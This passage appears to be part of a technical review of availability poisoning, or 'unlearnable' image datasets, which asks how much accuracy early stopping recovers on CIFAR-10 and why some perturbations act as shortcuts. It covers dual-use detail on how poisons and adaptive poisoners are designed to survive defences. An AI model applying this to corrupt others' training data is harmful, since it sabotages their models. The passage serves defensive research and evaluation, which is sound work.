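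Part of the difference is probably how common the poison was. Wallace and colleagues added about one poisoned example per 1,350 clean ones, Wan and colleagues had about one in 50, and Li, Koren and colleagues had one in ten. The starting point may matter too. A pretrained language model can already recognise a negative review, so a hateful sentence labelled "positive" conflicts with its earlier training. An image model with random weights hasn't yet learned to recognise frogs, and a fixed patch is easier to learn than the appearance of a frog. The measurements also differ, since the two text studies tracked success on new inputs and the image study tracked the loss on training examples. Despite these differences, the results show that models don't always learn poison late.

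### When every image is poisoned

The analogy is weakest for an unlearnable dataset, where the labels are correct and usually every image carries a perturbation. In the frog example, all 5,000 images would support linking the label "frog" to both the frog perturbation and the shape of a frog. The model would have no small group of exceptions to learn last, and there would be no conflict between picture and label to give the poisoned images an unusually high loss.

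The perturbation is a consistent pattern in the training data, just as the frog is, and the model may learn it first. Some poisoning methods select for perturbations that are learned early. Error-minimising noise, for example, has to be easy for a barely trained surrogate to fit. The approximation for a small poisoned share doesn't support early stopping here either, because the share, ε, is 1.

Wan and colleagues' model trained on a dataset that was about 98% clean, so it is unsurprising that it was nearly as accurate as usual after two epochs. An unlearnable dataset also lacks this clean data, so a model trained on it has to learn what frogs look like from perturbed images of frogs. Whether it does so at any point is an empirical question that the results on rare poisons can't settle.

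In one respect, though, early stopping is better suited to availability poisoning than to the attacks that inspired the idea, because availability poisoning lowers accuracy on clean images. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) describes a targeted attack that makes imperceptible changes to some of the dog images in CIFAR-10 so that a model will classify one particular bird as a dog. Huang, Geiping and colleagues trained 72 networks on clean data, 72 with 0.5% of the data poisoned and 72 with 5%. The loss on the chosen bird separated into three distinct levels during training, but the validation curves of the three groups were indistinguishable, so a trainer looking at them would have no reason to prefer an earlier checkpoint. With an unlearnable dataset, a trainer who has clean validation images can keep the checkpoint where accuracy peaks and doesn't have to guess how far before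 the peak to stop.

Early stopping is practical because the trainer needs neither new code nor knowledge of the attack. The other defences that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues mention are more demanding. Adversarial training takes several extra gradient computations per batch, and diluting the poisoned images takes additional clean data. With early stopping, checking 5,000 validation images after each epoch of 50,000 training images adds roughly 3% to the computation, since checking an image takes about a third of the work of training on it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues argued that a low final test accuracy means little if the trainer can avoid it this easily, and that researchers should therefore judge poisons by their peak test accuracy.

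### The four premises

For an unlearnable dataset, the argument for stopping early rests on four premises:

1. At some checkpoint, the model has learned image features that are useful on clean data.
2. The model is accurate enough at that checkpoint to be worth having.
3. The trainer can identify the checkpoint.
4. The poisoner cannot remove it by designing the perturbations differently.

Let A(t) be the model's accuracy on clean test images at checkpoint t. The trainer can't see A(t) and instead picks the checkpoint t̂ with the best score on some validation set. The accuracy that the trainer ends up with is

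$$A(\hat t) = \max_t A(t) - \big(\max_t A(t) - A(\hat t)\big)$$

The first term on the right is the peak test accuracy across the saved checkpoints. The term in brackets is the accuracy lost by not choosing the best checkpoint.

The premise about useful features would fail if the model learned to rely on the perturbation within the first few steps and never learned anything else. Accuracy on clean images would then stay near 10% throughout training, and no earlier checkpoint would be worth restoring. Measuring clean accuracy during training tests this directly. Studies of whether models learn the perturbation or the image first help explain the result, and experiments with other learning rates and starting weights test whether it depends on a particular training setup.

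A checkpoint's value depends on the trainer's alternatives. An accuracy of 60% on CIFAR-10 is six times better than guessing, but clean data would give far more, and so would adversarial training if the perturbation were ordinary error-minimising noise. A 60% model is therefore mainly useful to a trainer who has neither option, and who might use it as it is or train it further. Researchers test for a useful checkpoint by measuring peak test accuracy, which is an upper limit on what a trainer can get from the saved checkpoints because it is found using the clean test set.

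How close the trainer gets to that limit depends on the third premise, that the trainer can identify the checkpoint. A validation set taken from the poisoned data may favour a checkpoint that has learned the perturbation, so the relevant experiments compare validation sets. If clean accuracy is high for only two epochs, a trainer who saves a checkpoint every ten epochs will probably miss that period, even with perfect validation data. Changes to the training schedule can lengthen or shorten the period, so they are also relevant to this premise.

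The assumption that the poisoner didn't plan for early stopping matters less to a trainer who already has the dataset, because those images are fixed. It matters more to an owner choosing how to protect photographs, and to anyone claiming that early stopping defeats availability poisoning in general. A poisoner who expects the defence could look for perturbations that keep clean accuracy low at every checkpoint, and the relevant evidence comes from experiments with such adaptive poisoners.

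Targeted poisoning provides a precedent for designing perturbations to work throughout training. *MetaPoison* computed its perturbations on 24 surrogate models, each at a different epoch, so that the poisoned images would push a model towards misclassifying one target image at any stage of training. Perturbations made with a single surrogate were ineffective. But when *MetaPoison* tried to make models fail on images in general by perturbing only part of the training set, the error rate rose by just a few percentage points.

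## How much accuracy stopping early recovers

Keeping the best checkpoint instead of the last one can recover anywhere from none to more than half of the accuracy lost to a perturbation. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured the gain for 25 kinds of perturbation on CIFAR-10. It ranged from 0 to 58 percentage points, with a median of 14.

### Peak and final accuracy

With A(t) again standing for accuracy on clean test images at checkpoint t, a run of T epochs with one checkpoint per epoch has

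$$A_{\text{peak}} = \max_{1 \le t \le T} A(t), \qquad A_{\text{final}} = A(T)$$

The peak can't be lower than the final accuracy, because the last checkpoint is one of the candidates. Here T is 100.

Researchers choose the peak by accuracy on the clean test set, so it is an upper limit on what a trainer can get by stopping early, but only among the checkpoints they evaluated in that run. If they tested once per epoch, as is usual, the first test came after about 390 training steps, and they would have missed any earlier peak. A run with different starting weights or a different learning rate has its own peak. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error at 57% accuracy is about half a point, so the highest score among many checkpoints probably overstates that checkpoint's true accuracy by a point at most.

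### Twenty-five perturbations

The 25 perturbations comprised nine error-maximising, two error-minimising, seven region and seven low-frequency patterns. The paper plots a clean training run but doesn't state its accuracy. Other studies report about 92% to 95% for ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2023) reports 94.4% for a 60-epoch schedule, and the last column of the table below uses that figure.

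| Perturbation | Final accuracy (%) | Peak accuracy (%) | Points regained | Points still lost against clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-maximising, 250 steps | 8.15 | 57.30 | 49 | 37 |
| Random noise, class-wise | 11.64 | 66.58 | 55 | 28 |
| Four regions, class-wise | 11.45 | 24.51 | 13 | 70 |
| Error-minimising, class-wise | 19.19 | 33.22 | 14 | 61 |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 32.83 | 33.77 | 1 | 61 |
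| Low-frequency, 4 by 4 | 48.59 | 48.59 | 0 | 46 |

Perturbations that leave similar accuracy at the end of training can have very different peak accuracies. Final accuracies under the four regions and class-wise random noise perturbations are 0.2 points apart, but their peaks are 42 points apart. Nine of the 25 perturbations left a final accuracy below 20%, and the peaks for those nine ranged from 25% to 70%.

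Sandoval-Segura and colleagues concluded that final accuracy does not correlate well with peak accuracy. Across all 25 perturbations, their figures give a correlation coefficient of about 0.6, which is not especially low, but much of that correlation comes from five weak perturbations that left both accuracies high. A poisoner would consider using only the 20 that brought final accuracy below 50%. Among those, the coefficient is about 0.07, so final accuracy barely predicts peak accuracy.

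The ranking of perturbations therefore depends on whether final or peak accuracy is used. The 250-step error-maximising perturbation gives the lowest final accuracy of all 25, but only the fifteenth-lowest peak accuracy. Sample-wise error-minimising noise gives the fifteenth-lowest final accuracy and the fifth-lowest peak. The four-region pattern gives the lowest peak, so on this evidence it protects best against a trainer who stops early, though its coloured squares are slightly visible.

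For seven perturbations, stopping early raised accuracy by about one percentage point or less. Four of these were too weak to need a defence, since the model still finished with 75% to 87% accuracy. The other three, sample-wise error-minimising noise and two low-frequency patterns, left final accuracies of 33% to 49%. With the 4 by 4 low-frequency pattern, no earlier checkpoint was more accurate than the last one.

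The one-point gain from stopping early on sample-wise error-minimising noise may be due more to an unusually high final accuracy than to a low peak. Final accuracy was lower for the other versions of this noise mentioned earlier, as well as in Qin and colleagues' benchmark (21%) and the 2023 paper by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues (25%). With a final accuracy of 21% and the same 34% peak, stopping early would have gained 13 points. The trainer would have ended up with the same model either way, so the peak is a more useful number than the gain.

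### "Seven times less effective"

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues described the 250-step error-maximising perturbation as seven times less effective when training stops at epoch 8. They divided the peak accuracy (57.30) by the final accuracy (8.15), which gives about 7.0. The division is correct, but a poisoner's success is better measured by how much accuracy the model has lost than by how much it still has.

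Against clean training at 94.4%, the perturbation costs 86 points at the end of the run and 37 points at the best checkpoint. By that measure, stopping early makes it about 2.3 times less effective. The same comparison gives the share of the lost accuracy that the trainer gets back:

$$\frac{A_{\text{peak}} - A_{\text{final}}}{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{final}}} = \frac{57.30 - 8.15}{94.4 - 8.15} \approx 57\%$$

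The ratio of accuracies can also rank perturbations in the wrong order. With class-wise random noise, stopping early recovers 66% of the lost accuracy and gives a better model than it does with the error-maximising perturbation, but the ratio is lower, at 5.7. The error-maximising perturbation has the higher ratio mainly because the final accuracy it is divided by is 8.15% rather than 11.64%. That difference hardly matters, since both final models are about as good as guessing.

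Some of the remaining 37 points are lost to stopping early rather than to the perturbation. At epoch 8 the learning rate is still 0.1, and a model trained on clean images would also be well short of 94% by then. A trainer who has to stop that early misses the improvement that normally comes later in the schedule.

### What a partly recovered model is worth

An accuracy of 57% or 67% is far above guessing, but other defences do much better. In their 2023 paper, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested adversarial training on all the perturbations in the table except the low-frequency one. Accuracy was between 85% and 87% for each, at least 19 points above the peak in the 2022 study and 61 points above it for the four-region pattern. Early stopping still takes much less computation than adversarial training.

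The low peaks are also worse than what a trainer could get from a small amount of clean data. In the 2023 paper, a ResNet-18 with random weights reached 36% accuracy when only its last layer was trained, using 5,000 clean images. The best checkpoints for error-minimising noise and for four regions reached 25% to 34%. In those cases, a trainer with 5,000 clean labelled images for choosing a checkpoint would do better to ignore the poisoned data and train on the clean images.

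The same experiment shows that a checkpoint can contain more useful information than its accuracy suggests. The researchers saved the network after every epoch of training on poisoned images, froze everything but the last layer, and fitted a new last layer to the 5,000 clean images. The best checkpoint for each dataset then reached 70% accuracy for targeted error-maximising perturbations, 67% for class-wise random noise, 48% for four regions and 40% for sample-wise error-minimising noise. For class-wise error-minimising noise it reached 34%, slightly less than the untrained network.

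So peak accuracy is the most a trainer can get by using a checkpoint as it is, but training a checkpoint further may exceed it. The best checkpoint to train further may also not be the one with the highest accuracy. With the error-maximising perturbations, the features became more useful throughout training even as accuracy on clean images collapsed, and the final checkpoint reached nearly 70% with a new last layer. A trainer with enough clean data to refit that layer would end up with lower accuracy by stopping at the accuracy peak. With random noise and autoregressive noise, useful features appeared only in the first epochs, and further training damaged them.

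### Do stronger attacks make stronger poisons?

Error-maximising perturbations are adversarial examples crafted against a trained model. Fowl and colleagues found that crafting them with more gradient steps, which strengthens the attack, lowered final accuracy. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested whether a stronger attack also lowers peak accuracy and concluded that it does not.

They measured an attack's strength by its number of gradient steps and by its transferability, meaning how often the perturbed images fool networks that the attack was not designed against. To measure transferability, they trained a ResNet-18, a VGG-19, a MobileNet and a GoogLeNet on clean CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and calculated the share of perturbed images that each network misclassified.

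The experiment compared three kinds of attack. The first three rows below use ordinary projected gradient descent. The next three use a variant with momentum, which moves each pixel according to a running total of past gradients, not just the latest one. The last three change the image's colours with a single function that maps each colour to a new one. One of these also shifts pixels slightly in space, and another combines the colour change and the shift with projected gradient descent. The colour attacks are not restricted to the usual maximum change of 8/255 per pixel value.

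| Attack | Surrogate | Steps | Average share misclassified (%) | Final accuracy (%) | Peak accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | ResNet-50 | 10 | 17 | 61.84 | 83.43 |
| Gradient descent | ResNet-50 | 100 | 80 | 11.59 | 45.02 |
| Gradient descent | ResNet-18 | 250 | 92 | 8.15 | 57.30 |
| Momentum | ResNet-18 | 10 | 34 | 25.27 | 71.18 |
| Momentum | ResNet-18 | 100 | 41 | 14.58 | 69.05 |
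| Momentum | ResNet-18 | 250 | 38 | 12.36 | 70.20 |
| Colour | ResNet-18 | 100 | 60 | 86.93 | 87.09 |
| Colour and spatial | ResNet-18 | 100 | 85 | 83.37 | 83.82 |
| Colour, spatial and gradient descent | ResNet-18 | 100 | 91 | 80.00 | 80.31 |

The paper's main example is the 250-step attack, which transfers better than the 100-step one but leaves a peak 12 points higher. Either the extra steps or the change of surrogate could account for the higher peak, because the researchers computed the 100-step perturbations on a ResNet-50 and the 250-step ones on a ResNet-18.

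Two of the gradient-descent attacks share a surrogate, a ResNet-50. Going from 10 to 100 steps made the poison much stronger by either measure of accuracy, with peak accuracy falling from 83% to 45%. This contradicts the paper's general statement that more steps do not lower the peak.

The momentum attacks are a cleaner test of the number of steps, since all three used a ResNet-18 surrogate. Going from 10 to 250 steps halved the final accuracy but left the peak at about 70%. A poisoner who looked only at final accuracy would think the extra computation was worthwhile, but it made no difference to a trainer who stopped at the peak. However, the extra steps barely made the attack more transferable, so this is weak evidence about what a stronger attack would do.

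The colour attacks give better support for the paper's conclusion. The four networks misclassified 91% of the images with all three changes combined, close to the 92% for the 250-step attack, but a model trained on those images still finished with 80% accuracy. Perhaps recolouring an image can confuse a trained classifier without adding a pattern that a new one can connect to the label. By contrast, the four networks misclassified only 12% of the images with class-wise random noise, but a model trained on those images finished with just 12% accuracy.

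Transferability is a poor guide to how well a perturbation works as a poison across different kinds of attack, though it may still be useful within one kind. Among the colour attacks, peak accuracy was up to 7 points lower for the more transferable ones. The momentum attacks follow the same pattern, but their peaks differ by only 2 points, which could easily be chance.

### How much the figures vary between runs

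Sandoval-Segura and colleagues reported one peak and one final accuracy for each perturbation, without repeated runs or error bars. Later papers indicate how much final accuracy can vary. *Reversible Unlearnable Examples* (2026) repeated each training run six times and reported a standard deviation below one point for error-minimising noise under every type of data augmentation tested. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2026) reported larger spreads, from 0.5 to 5.4 points depending on the perturbation, when the trainer used no defence. With one defence, the spread reached 18 points.

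Variation on this scale can't explain a gain of 49 points, but it makes the rankings of close results unreliable. The 16-region pattern peaked at 24.54%, only 0.03 points above the four-region one, and the peaks for the two forms of error-minimising noise differ by about half a point. Peaks may also vary more between runs than final accuracies do, because they often come while the learning rate is high and accuracy is changing quickly. Testing this would require several runs per perturbation, recording both the epoch and the height of each peak.

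### What papers report now

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues argued for perturbations that models learn quickly, citing a correlation between peak accuracy and learning speed. They also called for judging perturbations by peak accuracy, but this has had little visible effect on papers from 2025 and 2026, whose main results usually give a single test accuracy for each perturbation and network.

Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, tested once, after 100 epochs of training, and reported 12.8% accuracy for their method against 92.1% for clean data. They noted that researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate unlearnability. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) also compared a single accuracy, 28.1%, with 95.1% for clean training. An owner cannot learn from either comparison how accurate the model was halfway through training.

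Even researchers who know about the problem tend to leave out the peak accuracy. Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, acknowledged earlier findings of high peaks followed by lower final accuracy, and argued that a single accuracy figure is not enough. They instead count the weights in a layer for which a slight move can change the training loss a lot, average the count over training, and divide it by the count for a clean run. A lower ratio is supposed to mean less learnable data. The ratio was 0.19 for error-minimising noise and 1.64 for targeted error-maximising perturbations.

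Those two results agree with the peaks of 34% and 57% in the 2022 study, but two cases are too few to show that the measure predicts peak accuracy. The measure also averages over the whole run, so a trainer can't use it to judge whether a particular checkpoint is worth keeping. The tables still give only one test accuracy per perturbation.

In *SoK*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 187 papers on unlearnable data and on removing information from trained models. They warned against judging a model only by its current accuracy, because small changes to its weights can restore much of what it seemed not to have learned. They called protection that fails this way "shallow". Restoring an earlier checkpoint is a simpler way to get a better model, but their main comparison does not report how well it works.

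Final accuracy alone is an especially poor way to compare the strongest methods, because it is already close to the 10% expected from guessing. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reported 9.95% for its new method and 11.2% to 12.0% for three earlier ones. In the 2022 study, perturbations with final accuracies of 11% to 13% had peak accuracies ranging from 25% to 70%, so a difference of one or two points in final accuracy is little help in predicting which method would best withstand early stopping.

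Leaving out the peak accuracy reached during training can also make other defences look more useful than they are. *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (Zhu, Yu and Gao, 2023) proposed a defence that combines strong data augmentation with adversarial noise. Against error-maximising perturbations, it raised the accuracy of ResNet-18 from 7% to 61%. But the paper also reports that ordinary training on the same perturbations reached 62% at its highest point across four initial learning rates. A trainer who could identify that checkpoint would have done as well without the new defence. Image compression and adversarial training did improve on that peak, reaching 84% and 85% in the same comparison.

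## Why some perturbations are learned before the images

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that, among the 25 perturbations in their 2022 study, the faster a model learned a perturbation, the lower the model's peak test accuracy tended to be. This suggests why stopping early helps much more against some perturbations than others.

### Learning speed and peak accuracy

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured learning speed by the first epoch at which the training loss was below 0.5, and plotted it against peak test accuracy. They acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary, but defend it because nearly 85% of the perturbations reached it by epoch 10. About 21 of the 25 perturbations therefore share only ten possible values. A perturbation that the model learns in 50 training steps also gets the same value as one that takes 350, because both fall within the first epoch.

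A plausible explanation for the correlation is that when a model becomes confident in the first epoch by using the perturbation, it has little gradient left for learning the shapes of frogs and trucks.

But the correlation could also arise because some perturbations are ineffective. The colour attacks, for example, barely harmed the final model, so it must have learned mostly from the images, which takes longer than learning a simple pattern. Ineffective perturbations would then show both slow learning and a high peak, even if speed had no effect on the peak among the effective ones.

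The synthetic patterns only partly support the correlation. With low-frequency noise, adding more waves generally slowed learning and raised the peak, which reached 76% for the most complex pattern. With coloured regions, models generally learned faster as the number of regions grew. The peak fell to about 25% at four and 16 regions, then rose to 67% at 1,024. Beyond 16 regions, faster learning went with a higher peak, the opposite of the overall trend. A low training loss doesn't show which features produced it, so speed measured this way is at best a rough guide to what the model learned first.

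### Shortcuts and linear separability

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, argued that models learn perturbations because the perturbations work as shortcuts, features that predict the labels only in the training data. Their example of an ordinary shortcut is grass in photographs of cows. A network that relies on the grass fails to recognise a cow without it. Grass is easy to see, but a perturbation is faint and lies on top of the animal, so it was not obvious that a network would prefer the perturbation.

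They found that most perturbations are much simpler than images, in a measurable sense. A linear classifier multiplies every pixel value by a weight, sums the results into one total per class, and picks the class with the highest total. A dataset is linearly separable if some set of weights classifies every example correctly. CIFAR-10 is far from linearly separable, and the best linear classifier in their experiment got 49.9% of the clean training images right.

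Yu and colleagues then fitted linear classifiers to the perturbations alone, giving each the label of its image. The classifiers reached 100% accuracy on error-minimising noise and targeted error-maximising noise, and 91.5% on untargeted error-maximising noise. To check whether this accuracy came from the surrogate's activation function, which makes a network piecewise linear, they replaced it with a smooth one, but the results hardly changed.

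They also built separable perturbations to test whether these would act as poison. For each class, they chose a different corner of a high-dimensional cube, scattered random points around it, one for each image, and turned each coordinate of a point into a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. Generating the perturbations for CIFAR-10 took less than three seconds. ResNet-18's accuracy on clean images stayed low throughout training and ended at 13.5%, so early stopping could recover little.

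One of Yu and colleagues' own experiments shows that linear separability is not sufficient for a successful attack, although they concluded that it was. When they left out the patches and gave each pixel its own coordinate, the perturbations were just as separable, yet a model trained with random crops and flips kept a high test accuracy. A crop shifts the image by a few pixels. After such a shift, a patch of 8 by 8 pixels still mostly overlaps its original position, but a pattern that changes from one pixel to the next no longer lines up with itself. The shortcut therefore has to be simple after any changes the trainer makes to the images.

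A linear fit shows that a shortcut is available, but not that it causes the damage. In their 2023 paper, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested this by removing it. They fitted a linear classifier to the perturbed images, which gives one list of 3,072 weights per class, or ten directions in the space of images. They then subtracted from every image whatever part of it lay along those directions:

$$X_r = X - XQQ^\top$$

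Each row of X is an image, and the columns of Q are ten perpendicular unit vectors that span the classifier's weights. ResNet-18 was trained on the result. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Training data | Linear fit to perturbations alone | Linear fit to perturbed images | Final accuracy | Final accuracy after removing ten directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | – | 54 | 94 | 90 |
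| Random noise, class-wise | 100 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 100 | 100 | 25 | 65 |
| REM | 100 | 77 | 27 | 26 |
| Error-maximising, targeted | 100 | 62 | 8 | 15 |
| Autoregressive | 40 | 54 | 14 | 13 |

For class-wise random noise, removing ten of 3,072 dimensions brought accuracy back to the level of clean images treated the same way, which is good evidence that the linear pattern caused the harm. For the last three rows, removal restored almost no accuracy. The perturbations for REM and the error-maximising attack are separable on their own, but a linear classifier cannot separate them cleanly once they are mixed with images, so it doesn't find the right directions to remove.

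### How little it takes

A linear rule can classify perturbed images without any training. Zhu and colleagues, in their 2023 paper on detecting unlearnable examples, added a random noise pattern for each class to CIFAR-10, with every value either +8/255 or −8/255. They then took the dot product of each perturbed image with each of the ten patterns and chose the class with the largest result. This classified 49,963 of the 50,000 images correctly.

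Suppose an image x carries the pattern v_y of its class y. Its total for class k is

$$v_k \cdot (x + v_y) = v_k \cdot x + v_k \cdot v_y$$

If k is the correct class, each of the 3,072 tiny changes adds (8/255)² to the second term, for a total of 3.02. For any other class, positive and negative products mostly cancel, and the term is typically within about 0.05 of zero. The products in the first term also tend to cancel, because the signs of the pattern are unrelated to the picture.

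Zhu and colleagues also proved a theorem about this kind of noise. For N images with d values each, C classes and a budget of ε, the perturbed dataset is linearly separable with probability at least

$$1 - NC\left(2e^{-d\epsilon^2/18} + e^{-d/32}\right)$$

For CIFAR-10, N is 50,000 and C is 10, so NC is 500,000. With d = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, dε² is 3.02, and the first exponent is −3.02/18 = −0.168. This gives

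$$1 - 500{,}000 \times \left(2 \times 0.845 + e^{-96}\right) \approx -845{,}000$$

Every probability is at least zero, so a lower bound of minus 845,000 conveys no information. The bound would be negative even for a single image and class, because the bracket is already 1.69 before it is multiplied by the number of images and classes. The proof allows for the worst possible image, with every pixel value at its maximum, and real images are far from that case. With the same budget and the same number of images and classes, the bound rises above zero only when d exceeds about 253,000, which corresponds to colour images around 290 pixels square. At CIFAR-10's image size, a positive bound would require a budget of about 73/255, which would make the perturbation easily visible. The evidence that CIFAR-10 becomes almost separable at 8/255 is therefore the count of 49,963, not the theorem.

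Perturbation budgets below 8/255 are often enough to make the images almost linearly separable. When Zhu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on images with sample-wise error-minimising noise, the share classified correctly rose from 47% without perturbations to 77% at 1/255, 93% at 2/255 and 99.9% at 4/255. REM reached only 78% at 8/255, although it is an effective poison. They concluded that making the dataset linearly separable is sufficient for poisoning but not necessary.

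### Perturbations that are not linear

Autoregressive noise is a clearer exception, because even the perturbations alone are not linearly separable. In 2023 experiments by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, a linear classifier could fit only 40% of the perturbations, compared with 54% of clean CIFAR-10 images. The perturbations still reduced ResNet-18's final accuracy to 14%.

No fixed set of pixel weights matches all the patterns in a class, but a convolutional filter can detect the rule they share. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that effective perturbations are "simple" in a broader sense than linear separability. They do not explain why optimised perturbations are nearly always linearly separable.

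Work from 2026 went the other way and used nothing but a linear model. In *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, Liu and colleagues trained a linear classifier f on clean images and then adjusted each perturbation δ to lower the loss

$$\lambda\, L_{\text{CE}}(f(\delta), y) + (1-\lambda)\, L_{\text{KL}}\big(f(x-\delta), \text{uniform}\big)$$

The first term is low when the classifier can predict the correct label from the perturbation alone. The second is low when the classifier gives every class about the same probability after the perturbation is subtracted from the image. Setting λ to 0.9 puts most of the weight on the first term. The poisoner releases x − δ, and a network trained on such images learns to associate the subtracted pattern with the label.

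Making these perturbations for CIFAR-10 took about 40 seconds. ResNet-18 finished with 13% accuracy, and four other networks finished between 14% and 20%. A poisoner therefore doesn't need a deep surrogate to ruin a deep network. These final accuracies don't show whether the networks learned the perturbations before the images.

Liu and colleagues also proposed that unlearnable datasets in general work by making a deep network behave more like a linear one. They tested this by attacking trained models with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel value by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss. The attack exploits networks' nearly linear response to small changes, so they took a larger loss of accuracy as a sign of greater linearity. When the attack moved each pixel value by 1/255, models trained on half-perturbed data lost 10 to 25 percentage points more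 accuracy than models trained only on clean images, depending on the perturbation.

This is weak evidence for linearity, since a model that has learned to detect faint patterns should be vulnerable to them whether or not it is linear. Autoregressive noise produced one of the two largest extra losses, although a linear classifier can't separate it.

Zhu and colleagues tested linearity more directly. For a linear model, the output for a blend of two images equals the same blend of their separate outputs. The average squared difference between these two quantities was 0.0189 for a network trained on clean data and 0.0002 for one trained on class-wise error-minimising noise. The comparison is convincing only if both networks' outputs are on a similar scale, because smaller outputs would also give smaller differences.

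### When the perturbation and the image disagree

If a trained model relies on the perturbation, it should classify a frog image with a truck perturbation as a truck. Zhu and colleagues took the perturbation made for one test image and added it to a random image from a different class. For seven kinds of perturbation, including coloured regions, error-minimising noise and autoregressive noise, ResNet-18 predicted the perturbation's class at least 99.5% of the time and the image's class at most 0.2% of the time. The perturbations alone still produced the expected label in almost every case.

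Kim and Sandoval-Segura ran a similar test in *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024), using three versions of the CIFAR-10 test set. Each image had the perturbation of its own class in the first version, of another class in the second, and of a randomly chosen class in the third. A model that used only the perturbation would score 100%, 0% and 10%, respectively.

| Perturbation in the training data | Own class (%) | Another class (%) | Random class (%) |
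|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 100 | 0 | 10.4 |
| Four regions | 99.99 | 0.25 | 10.4 |
| Class-wise blur | 93.2 | 6.4 | 14.9 |
| One altered pixel per class | 86.3 | 0.9 | 12.4 |

The first two rows match the prediction almost exactly. The blur, which is visible and has no fixed budget, left the model some ability to use the pictures. The model's accuracy on clean images was 23%.

REM does not fit this account. When Liu and colleagues shuffled perturbations among images, models trained on the researchers' own linear perturbations still predicted the perturbation's label 96% of the time, but models trained on REM did so only 18% of the time. Perhaps a REM perturbation works as a signal only with the image it was made for. If so, it would be misleading to call it a shortcut that the model uses separately from the image.

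These tests used fully trained models, so they show which feature a model relies on after training but not which it learned first. A model that spent its first ten epochs learning features of the images could give the same results.

### An illustration with two features

Separability doesn't determine which feature a model learns first. Class-wise random noise and the four-region pattern are both perfectly separable, but stopping early recovers far more accuracy when the data is poisoned with the random noise. The following invented example, which doesn't model any real dataset, shows how a model can come to depend on one of two equally reliable shortcuts sooner than the other.

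Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two features. The image feature is v = y + e₂. The shortcut feature is u = ay + se₁ in training and u = se₁ at test time, when the perturbation is absent. The terms e₁ and e₂ are independent standard normal noise, a is the strength of the shortcut, and s is the standard deviation of its noise. The model computes f = w_u u + w_v v and predicts the sign of f. Both weights start at zero, and gradient descent lowers half the average squared error, ½E[(f − y)²], with so much data that sampling error doesn't matter.

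At test time the output is

$$f = w_v y + w_v e_2 + w_u s e_1$$

The first term points towards the correct label, and the other two are noise with a combined standard deviation of √(w_v² + s²w_u²). With r = w_u/w_v for the ratio of the weights and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, test accuracy is

$$A = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + s^2 r^2}}\right)$$

Accuracy therefore depends only on s and on how much the model relies on the shortcut relative to the image.

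When both weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the average product of its feature and the label. That average is a for the shortcut and 1 for the image, so r = a after this step.

Training ends when the gradient is zero, which requires

$$(a^2 + s^2)\,w_u + a\,w_v = a, \qquad a\,w_u + 2\,w_v = 1$$

The solution is w_u = a/(a² + 2s²) and w_v = s²/(a² + 2s²), so r = a/s². Substituting both values of r gives

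$$A_{\text{start}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + a^2 s^2}}\right), \qquad A_{\text{end}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + a^2/s^2}}\right)$$

Accuracy depends on the product of a and s at the start of training and on their ratio at the end. The table compares a weak shortcut with one whose signal and noise are both ten times as large.

| | a = 0.5, s = 0.1 | a = 5, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy after the first step | Φ(1/√1.0025) = 84% | Φ(1/√26) = 58% |
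| Test accuracy at the end | Φ(1/√26) = 58% | Φ(1/√26) = 58% |
| Average squared training error at the end | 0.037 | 0.037 |
| Steps until that error is below 0.1, at a learning rate of 0.01 | about 730 | 5 |

With the weak shortcut, accuracy is still 84% after 200 steps, then falls to 78% after 1,000 and 65% after 2,000. With the strong shortcut, accuracy never changes. When s = 1, both features are equally noisy and every update keeps the weights in the same proportion, so r stays at 5 throughout training.

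The two perturbations are equally effective against a fully trained model, giving the same test accuracy and training error, but a trainer who stopped early would get 84% accuracy with one and 58% with the other. The difference comes from scale alone. Multiplying a feature by ten doesn't change how well it predicts the label, and the final weights compensate for the change, but it makes the gradient on that feature's weight larger, so the model relies on the feature sooner. The example also reproduces the correlation from the 2022 study, since the shortcut that the model learns faster has the lower peak.

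In a real network, a shortcut's strength presumably depends on how strongly the early layers respond to the pattern as well as on the pixel budget. A test by Zhu and colleagues fits this idea. They added random noise of 32/255, four times the budget, to the bare perturbations and measured how well trained models classified them. Accuracy was still 76% to 99% for coloured regions and error-minimising noise, which had peak accuracies of 25% to 34% in the 2022 study. It was only 18% for class-wise random noise, which had a peak of 67%. The perturbations that were easiest to detect through noise also left the least accuracy for early stopping to recover, though this rests on a handful of cases.

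The example oversimplifies training because its image feature is a single number that needs no learning, so accuracy is highest after a single step. A network with random weights has to learn features for recognising frogs before it can use them.

### The first epochs of a real network

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Data Privacy*, followed this process in a ResNet-18 trained on an unlearnable version of CIFAR-10. For about three epochs, accuracy rose on both the perturbed training images and the clean test images. Training accuracy then climbed steeply while test accuracy fell. They concluded that the network first learns features of both the images and the perturbation, then becomes trapped in learning the perturbation. They called the early period a "golden window" for learning from the images.

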